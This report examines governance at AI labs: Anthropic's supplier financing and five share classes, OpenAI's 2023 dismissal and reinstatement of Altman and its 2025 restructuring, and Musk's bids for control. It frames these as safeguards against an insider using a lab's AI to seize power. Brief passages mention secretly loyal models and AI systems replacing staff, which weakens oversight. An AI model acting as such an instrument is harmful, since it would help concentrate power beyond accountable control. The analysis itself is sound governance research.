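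Some of the funding is in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion of them to cover Anthropic's lease payments, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% and the notes can convert at 85% of the market price. At that discount, $1 billion of debt would become about $1.18 billion of shares, so the lender's claim on the company grows when the company is doing badly.

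A larger stake does not necessarily bring more control. Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Amazon has no board seat or board observer. NDTV Profit also reports that the contract caps its stake at 12%. Asianet Newsable puts the stake at 14.7% after the listing, while Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) gives close to 11% on a fully diluted basis, which counts shares that Anthropic may still have to issue. The cap presumably applies to the diluted figure, since 14.7% would exceed it.

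Broadcom has even guaranteed part of its customer's debt. In October 2026, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom will pay the difference. If $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $9 billion. According to UA.News, Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion, which gives it strong reasons to keep Anthropic in business.

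### Who depends on whom?

Anthropic could manage without its suppliers' money for a while, so threatening to withhold the next $5 billion would give them little leverage. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines, and about $70.7 billion of its commitments fell due in the following twelve months. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its public offering had closed with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, raising about $93.5 billion, a small part of which went to its co-founders. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and three other chip companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

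Withholding computing capacity would be far more serious. Anthropic told investors that demand for advanced AI would probably exceed supply, and that losing capacity or paying more for it could damage the business. It also relies on the cloud companies to reach customers. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The platforms kept about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales in 2025, according to a Reuters estimate in Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). They can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms.

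When an AI lab has several suppliers, each one has less control over it. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, so it could move some work if one of them refused to supply it. It is also leasing more equipment directly. A cloud company can switch off a customer's access to its servers, but a company that leases out chips in someone else's data centre would probably have to go to court to get them back.

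But the suppliers are not fully independent of one another. Broadcom produces Google's AI chips, and the two companies accounted for more than half of the $518 billion in the September draft. Anthropic may not find spare capacity elsewhere when it needs it. Some suppliers also depend on outside lenders. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that they might deliver late, charge more or supply less if they lost that financing, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). A credit crisis could affect several of them at once.

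The suppliers also have a lot to lose. Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $159 billion at the offer price and Google's about $147 billion, and much of that value would disappear if either company crippled the lab. Amazon has built a data-centre campus dedicated to Anthropic's models. Google's chips are also harder than Nvidia's to lease to someone else, because fewer customers can use them, according to an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA. One cloud company told the FTC's investigators that it could always resell the capacity, but it was describing a much smaller business.

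Cloud suppliers can't be relied on to stop a power grab. A supplier that suspected an insider of planning one would have to cut off the lab's computing based on incomplete information, risking a lawsuit for breach of contract and damaging its own investment. It might also need other suppliers to join in, since the lab could otherwise move its most important work to them. Even a short interruption could help if it came while the lab was using AI to speed up its own research. Later, the lab might already have the computing capacity it needed, or the support of a government willing to seize more.

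Favouring an insider's lab over its rivals would be easier, since a cloud company could do that alone. FTC staff said cloud companies might limit other developers' access to computing capacity to favour their partners. They found that one cloud company had been unable to serve a growing number of start-ups in 2023, when chips were scarce. They did not show that it had turned the start-ups away to protect its partner, and the shortage alone could have had much the same effect.

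## Who holds the votes at the leading AI companies?

Unlike a cloud contract, a large enough block of shareholder votes lets its holder elect the directors, who can then dismiss the chief executive. If every share carries one vote, anyone rich enough can in principle buy that power. Anthropic, SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet have all issued several classes of shares, so nobody can buy it there without the founders' cooperation.

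Supervoting shares give their holders a far larger share of the votes than of the company. If a founder owns 10% of a company in ten-vote shares and everyone else holds one-vote shares, he has about 53% of the votes. Non-voting shares give investors a claim on profits but no say in electing directors. A company can also issue a single share with a fixed power, such as choosing certain directors, even if that share is worth nothing. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies going public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

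### Founders with extra votes

Google and Facebook both created supervoting shares before they went public. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta, Facebook's parent company, though he owned a much smaller share of the stock. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. Page and Brin gave up their executive posts in 2019, but their votes let them dismiss the chief executive. Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive as well as its majority vote holder, so nobody can dismiss him without his consent.

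Elon Musk has even more control at SpaceX, which absorbed xAI earlier in 2026. He had about 85% of the votes before SpaceX went public in June, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. Most of those votes came from ten-vote shares, of which he held around 94%. The IPO can't have changed this much, because SpaceX raised $85.7 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, which made the new shares only about 5% of the company. Assuming he sold nothing, his 85% would have fallen only to about 81% even if every older share had carried one vote.

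Shareholders who can't win a vote can usually sue, but SpaceX has made that very difficult. It uses a Texas rule that blocks lawsuits from shareholders who together own less than 3% of the stock, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offer price. It also requires arbitration, which prevents investors from bringing a class action. At Tesla, a man with nine shares persuaded a court to cancel Musk's pay package, although Musk got it back on appeal. Musk has enough control over SpaceX that he can't be thrown out, though he said in 2025 that he wanted enough control over Tesla to guide it, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

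### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic has divided control between its founders and a trust. Press reports on its prospectus, including Lichtenberg's and one by Financial Express, describe five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
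| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the board | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can cast its 50.1% of the vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute that percentage. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

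Each founder also has about 1.6% of the votes through their own Class A shares, according to Financial Express, so the seven have around 61% if they all agree. They own only about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A founder can give away 98% of their shares and still keep their say. The Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

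Founder LLC doesn't choose most of the board, though. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and holders of the Class F and Class A shares elect the other three, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. But a majority of directors can normally dismiss a chief executive, and the trust could replace its four directors until a majority would do it. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought in 2023 that the company could have a leadership crisis like OpenAI's, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

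In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees get their Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. On that reading, the trust is strongest when the founders are divided or the employees side with it, and the employees could decide a serious dispute.

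Amazon and Google have no such role, despite owning much more of Anthropic than the founders do. Amazon has 14.7% of the stock and Google has 13.7%, all of it Class N, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon would own 23.8% if it converted all its notes into shares, but it chose not to waive its 12% cap. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Google has a cap of 14.99%.

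Class N shares become Class A shares, and regain their votes, when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake to one person, the buyer would have about a fifth of the Class A shares and about a tenth of all the votes. The buyer would still lose to four founders who voted together. But if one founder left and the other six split three to three, the Class F share would follow the Class A vote, and the buyer's stake could decide the result.

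### OpenAI before a flotation

OpenAI's ownership is harder to describe because its shares aren't publicly traded. In the October 2025 restructuring that gave Microsoft its 27%, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation got about 26%, and employees and other investors got the remaining 47%. OpenAI has raised more money since then, so these figures are probably out of date. They are also a poor guide to control, since the Foundation appoints the board even though its stake was slightly smaller than Microsoft's.

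OpenAI had not gone public when Anthropic did in November 2026, though The Korea Times describes it as the industry's next major listing. A company can have the US securities regulator review a draft prospectus confidentially, but must publish it at least 15 days before marketing the shares to investors. Until OpenAI publishes one, outsiders can't tell whether it plans to give anyone special voting rights.

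### Does shutting investors out make a lab safer?

The best argument for Anthropic's structure as a defence against power grabs is that it could make it harder for a hostile buyer to take over the lab and so become an insider. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that the structure could obstruct an unwanted merger or an offer to buy out shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

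Anthropic also wants to be able to make decisions that cost its investors money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company's prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Anthropic restricted access to a model with strong hacking abilities, and it chose not to build image and video generators to save computing capacity for research and safety. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make the company's systems safe and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That promise would be less believable if Amazon and Google could vote him out.

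Governance critics object that the same arrangement protects bad leaders as well as good ones. *Misalignment Under the Radar* (2024) argues that votes out of proportion to ownership insulate insiders from the investors whose money they use. Its examples include "golden shares", which give their holder special powers. Anthropic's Class F and Class T shares closely resemble these. Anthropic told investors that the founders' interests might differ from theirs. It is also using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, according to a Reuters report published by KSL.

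The evidence on shareholder returns is mixed. *Misalignment Under the Radar* cites earlier research in which companies with both unequal votes and staggered board elections did worse than stock market indices. But Ritter found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing. Neither result is much evidence about power grabs, because a founder could make shareholders very rich while misusing a lab's AI.

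Davidson and colleagues treated shareholder oversight as one protection against such a founder, but it would probably be weak. Shareholders usually vote once a year and depend on the company for much of their information. They wouldn't see a secret loyalty in a model, and some might back a founder who promised them a share of the proceeds. The directors are better placed to act, since they can demand information and dismiss an executive within days.

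Excluding investors therefore matters most at companies where nobody else can remove the person in charge. At SpaceX, Musk controls the votes that elect the board, and very few shareholders could sue him. At Anthropic, a chief executive planning a power grab would have to worry about six other founders, a trust that picks most of the directors, and employees who hold some votes.

He would also face a much lower bar to suing. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Delaware law lets investors who together own $2 million of such a company's listed shares sue over directors' failure to do this, though it gives directors a lot of discretion.

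### What an outsider could still do

A patron who wants help from Meta or SpaceX has to persuade one person. At Anthropic, he would need four founders to control the Class F share, and they would elect only three of the seven directors. To get a board majority, he would also have to win over one of the trust's directors.

Cash alone probably wouldn't win over a founder. Each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and all seven have pledged to give away 80% of theirs. A patron could more plausibly offer things that money doesn't easily buy, such as scarce chips, permission to build data centres or protection from a hostile government. One founder's loyalty could be valuable even without control of the votes, because all seven have senior roles or close contacts inside the lab and could, for example, warn a patron of the board's plans. A patron can't get a founder's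 seat by buying the founder's shares, since the shares don't bring membership of Founder LLC and a founder who sells too many can lose their place in it.

The trustees may offer a shorter route to the board. If the trust decides by majority, a patron who persuaded three of its five trustees could choose four directors without any founder's help. One seat was empty in October 2026. The other four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

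Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. A patron could in principle fund their outside careers and causes or offer them access to people in government, though nothing suggests that anyone has tried. Anthropic said when it created the trust that trustees would choose their successors, so a patron who gained influence over a majority might keep it for years. Even then, the directors would have to follow Anthropic's rules on its public purpose, and, if thezvi is right, the founders and employees could step in.

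Investors could also refuse to provide more money, but Anthropic has enough cash to operate without it for a while. Its largest shareholders can't easily protest by selling. The founders and anyone who owns more than 0.5% of the company must keep most of their shares for up to a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). After that, heavy selling could lower the share price, making it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and pay staff in stock.

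Lenders may gain more influence than shareholders. Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic would like to borrow in the debt markets at some point. A lender gets no vote, but it can require its approval for large asset sales or further borrowing, and can demand early repayment if the company breaks the loan agreement. Those terms could limit what the founders do with Anthropic's money without giving the lender any say over its models.

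## What part did investors play in OpenAI's 2023 crisis and 2025 restructuring?

Microsoft had no vote in electing OpenAI's directors in 2023, just as Amazon and Google have none at Anthropic today. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion. Five days later he was reinstated, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

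Much of the detail comes from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Witnesses testified under oath, but many had money or a reputation at stake, and Musk's side chose which documents to file to support his claims. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it didn't settle whose account was right.

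### A board that didn't answer to investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its board had decided that donations would never cover the cost of its research, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The law professors Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) explain in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* how the nonprofit's board kept control, whoever put in the money. The nonprofit owned a small company that ran the subsidiary as its general partner. The same company managed another business below the subsidiary, and Microsoft came to own 49% of that business. Investors signed papers warning that OpenAI's business might never make a profit and that they should think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

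They also accepted a limit on their returns, which is why people called the subsidiary a capped-profit company. The cap for the earliest investors was 100 times their investment, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted that such high caps were much of a constraint. In planning documents from early 2023, Microsoft aimed for a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

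OpenAI said in 2019 that only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and that those who did couldn't vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Court filings examined by the technology news site GeekWire show that Microsoft could nonetheless block "major decisions", such as a merger or a change of structure, because it had contributed 85% of the outside investors' money in 2019. Dismissing the chief executive isn't among the examples.

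Microsoft could also decide whether to invest again, which helped change OpenAI's priorities even though Microsoft had no vote. Mira Murati, later OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach a $100 million revenue target to keep Microsoft's investments coming. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales and marketing staff.

The board was weak because it depended on management for information. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned from screenshots on social media that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure needed leaders who kept the board informed, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

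### Five days in November

By November 2023, three departures had reduced the board to six people: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; Toner, who worked at a policy research centre; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence that Altman lied to colleagues and set executives against one another. His document for the board ran to 52 pages, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

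On Friday 17 November these four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They had told Murati the night before that she would be interim chief executive, and she warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. In their public statement they said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid". Brockman quit within hours, and several researchers followed. The board had the legal authority to make these changes, and Microsoft could not stop it.

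OpenAI's staff had an immediate reason to worry about money, because a sale of their shares had not closed. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading the purchase, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. On Saturday the sale was in doubt, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023). Three former employees who had planned to sell now expected the deal to collapse or to fetch a lower price, according to a report that The Loadstar quoted. Employees could see what a failed sale would cost them, so the buyers didn't have to threaten anyone.

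Microsoft was meanwhile preparing to take in those employees. Nadella texted Altman on Saturday morning that he had an idea, and by that evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, ready to file on Monday. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they had not yet earned. Thrive and other investors were also pressing for Altman's return, according to press reports at the time.

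On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. The board instead chose a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and his colleagues, so Altman could now run a well-funded laboratory whatever the board decided. The directors had also discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but Anthropic's chief executive declined.

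By Monday almost all of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever himself, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The directors still controlled the company that owned the models, but if the employees had left, there would soon have been hardly anyone to run them. Nadella said publicly that he wanted changes to OpenAI's governance (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

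On Tuesday Altman asked Microsoft's executives what they thought of possible new directors. They objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Nadella acknowledged in court that they objected because of the candidates' ties to Microsoft's competitors, according to GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought the economist Larry Summers was too risky, but Summers joined the board anyway. Nadella testified that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored his suggestions.

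OpenAI announced Altman's return late that night, with a board of D'Angelo, Summers and Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of Salesforce. The share sale had resumed by the time Altman returned to work on Wednesday 22 November. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the sale would cover up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more.

### Why did Altman win?

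Musk alleges that Microsoft helped to engineer a "coup" and seize the board, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. Altman's side had used the same word for his dismissal, though neither event was a coup in the political sense. McCauley testified that directors heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them about an "evil coup".

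Sutskever's testimony is the best evidence that Microsoft's offer mattered. He changed sides after Microsoft offered to hire everyone and most of the staff threatened to quit, because he thought the company would otherwise "be destroyed", according to *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026). He had also helped to build OpenAI and owned part of it, so it's hard to separate his concern for the company from his financial interest in it. His stake of about 1% was worth about $5 billion in November 2025, when the company was worth roughly $500 billion, and would have been worth about $860 million at the 2023 share-sale price.

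The revolt began before Microsoft had offered anybody a job. Resignations started on Friday, and Microsoft's chief technology officer wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would leave. These employees were already loyal, but Microsoft's offer made a mass resignation much less frightening for those who relied on their salaries.

Aprill and colleagues put more weight on the employees' own financial stake. They think the letter would have meant more if its signatories hadn't stood to profit from OpenAI's valuation. A $1 billion sale split equally among the 770 employees alone would have brought each about $1.3 million. Former employees and other shareholders could also sell, so the real average was probably lower, but it was still a great deal of money to lose over an unexplained decision. We can't tell from the letter how many people signed for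 the money, because employees who admired Altman or feared being on the losing side would have signed too.

The board made the crisis worse by explaining so little. Nadella testified that he never got a specific reason for Altman's dismissal and called the board's handling of it "amateur city". Toner later gave a fuller account, testifying to a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with no single cause. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports her testimony alongside his denial. Murati said Altman had told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive, according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026). An investigation under the new board concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

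If employees had heard all this on the Friday, some might have waited before choosing a side. But a better explanation would have told Sutskever and Murati little they didn't already know. Sutskever had written the case against Altman and still voted to bring him back. Murati shared many of the same concerns and reportedly tried to rehire Altman that weekend.

The employees were probably decisive, because OpenAI was worth little without them. Investors affected what employees stood to gain or lose by choosing either side. Staying under the old board could mean losing the share sale, while leaving meant a job at Microsoft, one of the richest companies in the world. Microsoft probably could not have won with money alone, since it would have had nobody to hire if the staff had supported the board.

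### Money that depended on a new structure

The capped-profit company survived the crisis, but it didn't suit investors who wanted to invest far more. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to replace it. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* said that the company needed to raise money on conventional terms and that its board couldn't directly consider investors' interests. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Investors in two earlier funding rounds had reportedly gained the right to reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI missed deadlines for ending the nonprofit's control.

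The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, are legally responsible for protecting charitable assets, and both objected. Under pressure from them, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, but it still planned to remove the caps on investors' profits. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* points out that investors reportedly pushed for this, which suggests that they expected enormous profits, since a cap of many times their investment would be worth fighting only if they thought they might reach it.

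SoftBank was leading a new funding round that depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of 2025. Microsoft also had leverage, since OpenAI couldn't restructure without its approval. One Microsoft executive testified that the company had "zero voting rights" in OpenAI but confirmed that Microsoft's veto covered the restructuring.

Microsoft could therefore negotiate the size of its stake from a strong position. Its bank, Morgan Stanley, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, put it at $353 billion. A low valuation presumably favoured Microsoft because its existing claim on profits was capped. If that claim was worth $60 billion, for example, it would justify 40% of a company worth $150 billion but only 17% of one worth $353 billion. The two sides settled on 32.5%, which fell to about 27% after SoftBank's group invested.

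### Did the nonprofit get enough?

When the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received its 26% stake in the new company, which Taylor (2025) valued at roughly $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. OpenAI didn't say publicly how many shares the Foundation would get.

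In return, the Foundation gave up its claim to every dollar above the investors' caps. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, puts the Foundation's earlier holding at around 2% of the equity plus that claim. Whether the exchange was fair depends mostly on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps entitled investors to $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI's value never exceeds $500 billion, the old claim is worth nothing and the new shares are worth $130 billion at that peak. If OpenAI reaches $10 trillion, the old claim is worth $9 trillion and the new shares are worth $2.6 trillion, plus whatever the warrant adds.

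So the restructuring gave the Foundation more in ordinary outcomes and less in extreme ones, where the profits would most affect the distribution of power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in both 2023 and 2025 without properly assessing what it got back. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he based his opinion on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume.

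OpenAI's lawyer replied that the Foundation's stake had grown to about $200 billion, and asked which part of its mission the Foundation couldn't afford. Schizer said a more careful board could have obtained more. Both may be right, since $200 billion is a vast sum for a charity but could still be less than the claim was worth. OpenAI also says independent financial advisers guided the Foundation's directors. Delaware's attorney general hired her own adviser before deciding not to object, but California relied on information from OpenAI, according to its agreement.

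### What the attorneys general secured

The Foundation kept its power over the board. Like Anthropic's trust, it holds a special class of shares, which OpenAI calls Class N, though these have nothing to do with Anthropic's non-voting Class N. The main conditions appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

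- Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its business or, with some exceptions, issue shares that vote on directors.
- On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk limits.
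- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must not sit on the company's board.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or surrendering its right to appoint directors.

These protections are stronger than investors originally wanted, but they have gaps. Both documents describe the Foundation's power to appoint directors as exclusive, but not its power to remove them, so other shareholders may have some part in removals. The safety committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, but it couldn't intervene in a secret internal project it didn't know about.

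The larger problem is that the Foundation, which supervises the company, has almost the same board as the company itself. In May 2026, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. Obsolete doubts that such a board would ever stand up to Altman again after what happened in 2023.

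### Authority without leverage

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court overruled them. They lost because they couldn't make 770 people keep working for them. Myerson argues that people obey a ruler because they expect others to obey him, and the same was true at OpenAI. Once the letter showed that nearly everyone was prepared to leave, the remaining employees had little reason to stay, and the directors faced running a company with almost no staff.

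Altman brought the staff and his investors brought the money, and together they won a corporate dispute with OpenAI's board. No one took control of a state or its courts, and regulators could still investigate OpenAI and Microsoft afterwards. The alliance was less successful against public officials. Two attorneys general, who needed neither OpenAI's staff nor Microsoft's money, made OpenAI abandon its plan to end the nonprofit's control, though the investors still got rid of the caps on their returns.

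OpenAI's 2023 crisis is discouraging for anyone relying on a board to stop an insider's power grab. The directors suspected that their chief executive was misleading them, fired him, and were defeated within a week. If AI systems did most of the research, a staff walkout would be a much weaker threat to whoever controlled those systems, whether that was the board or the executive.

Until then, investors can still use the kind of pressure that restored Altman. The 2025 conditions cover votes, share classes and safety reviews, but they don't stop a rich investor from offering jobs to OpenAI's staff the next time its board dismisses a chief executive.

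## How did Elon Musk try to control OpenAI, and what stopped him?

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and was one of its largest early donors. He asked for control of it in 2017, proposed merging it into his car company, Tesla, in early 2018, and led a $97.4 billion bid for its assets in 2025. All three attempts failed. In May 2026, when he already had his own frontier lab, he also lost a lawsuit that sought to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI's board.

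Much of what we know comes from emails that the two sides released while suing each other. OpenAI (2024) published its own selection as *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a title that broadly summarises its defence.

### A donor without shares

Musk and Altman were OpenAI's first co-chairs. The founding announcement said that donors had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020 (OpenAI court filing, 2025). Musk gave about $38 million of that (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), or roughly 29%. OpenAI had earlier said that he gave less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million (Fortune, 2024). At trial, OpenAI argued that Musk had promised $1 billion himself and never delivered it (AI Law Wiki, *Musk v Altman et al*), though the announcement had attributed the commitment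 to the donors as a group.

A nonprofit has no shares, so these gifts gave Musk no votes. He had a seat on the board, a title and the ability to stop giving. Microsoft got much more power from its first investment, in 2019, which came with a contractual right to block major decisions.

Musk's money also reached OpenAI through two donor-advised funds and a nonprofit linked to the start-up investor Y Combinator. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gets an immediate tax deduction, but can then only advise the charity on where the money should go. OpenAI's lawyers later argued that Musk had therefore given up any legal interest in the money before OpenAI received it, and had no right to sue over how OpenAI used it.

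### The demand for control

By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought they needed far more money than donors would give. In July Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wanted to expand the computing cluster from 600 to 5,000 graphics chips, which would cost up to $12 million for the equipment and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He thought AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware, and described funding as the biggest thing outside the founders' direct control.

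Musk agreed that the next step was a for-profit company. He had doubted the nonprofit form from the start, writing in November 2015 that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. In August 2017, when OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota, he told the others this was "the triggering event".

They negotiated for about six weeks. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and to be chief executive. Shivon Zilis, a go-between, reported on 4 September that he sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50–60%. He also wanted the first round of investors, in which he would hold a large majority, to appoint four directors, and the other founders to have three seats. On 15 September he registered a public benefit corporation to be the new OpenAI.

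Musk wrote that he would have this control at first but that this would change quickly, and he wanted a board that would eventually have twelve or more members. His terms would have been fairly ordinary at a start-up where one investor supplied most of the money. Nothing about them was illegitimate, and owning most of a small research company falls far short of seizing power.

Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected in an email to Musk and Altman on 20 September. They warned that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported. Musk had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they wrote that the negotiation had shown how important control was to him. OpenAI was supposed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind,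 would create. They therefore thought it unwise to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to.

The two co-founders also worried that Musk would change his mind about giving up control as AGI came closer. This is the commitment problem again. Musk could promise in 2017 to dilute his power later, but as majority owner he would decide whether to keep that promise when he had the most to gain from breaking it. Even if the co-founders believed he was sincere, they could still doubt that he, or anyone, would want to keep it once the company was close to AGI.

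In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. Altman was also a candidate for chief executive, and he got the job in 2019. He testified in 2026 that the founders hadn't wanted AGI under any one person's control, however good that person's intentions. That may well have been their view, but Altman also benefited from their refusal to give Musk control.

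### Tesla, and the end of the money

Musk answered the email within hours. He told the others either to do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding them until they committed to staying, because otherwise he thought he would be paying for other people's start-up. Altman replied that he still supported the nonprofit.

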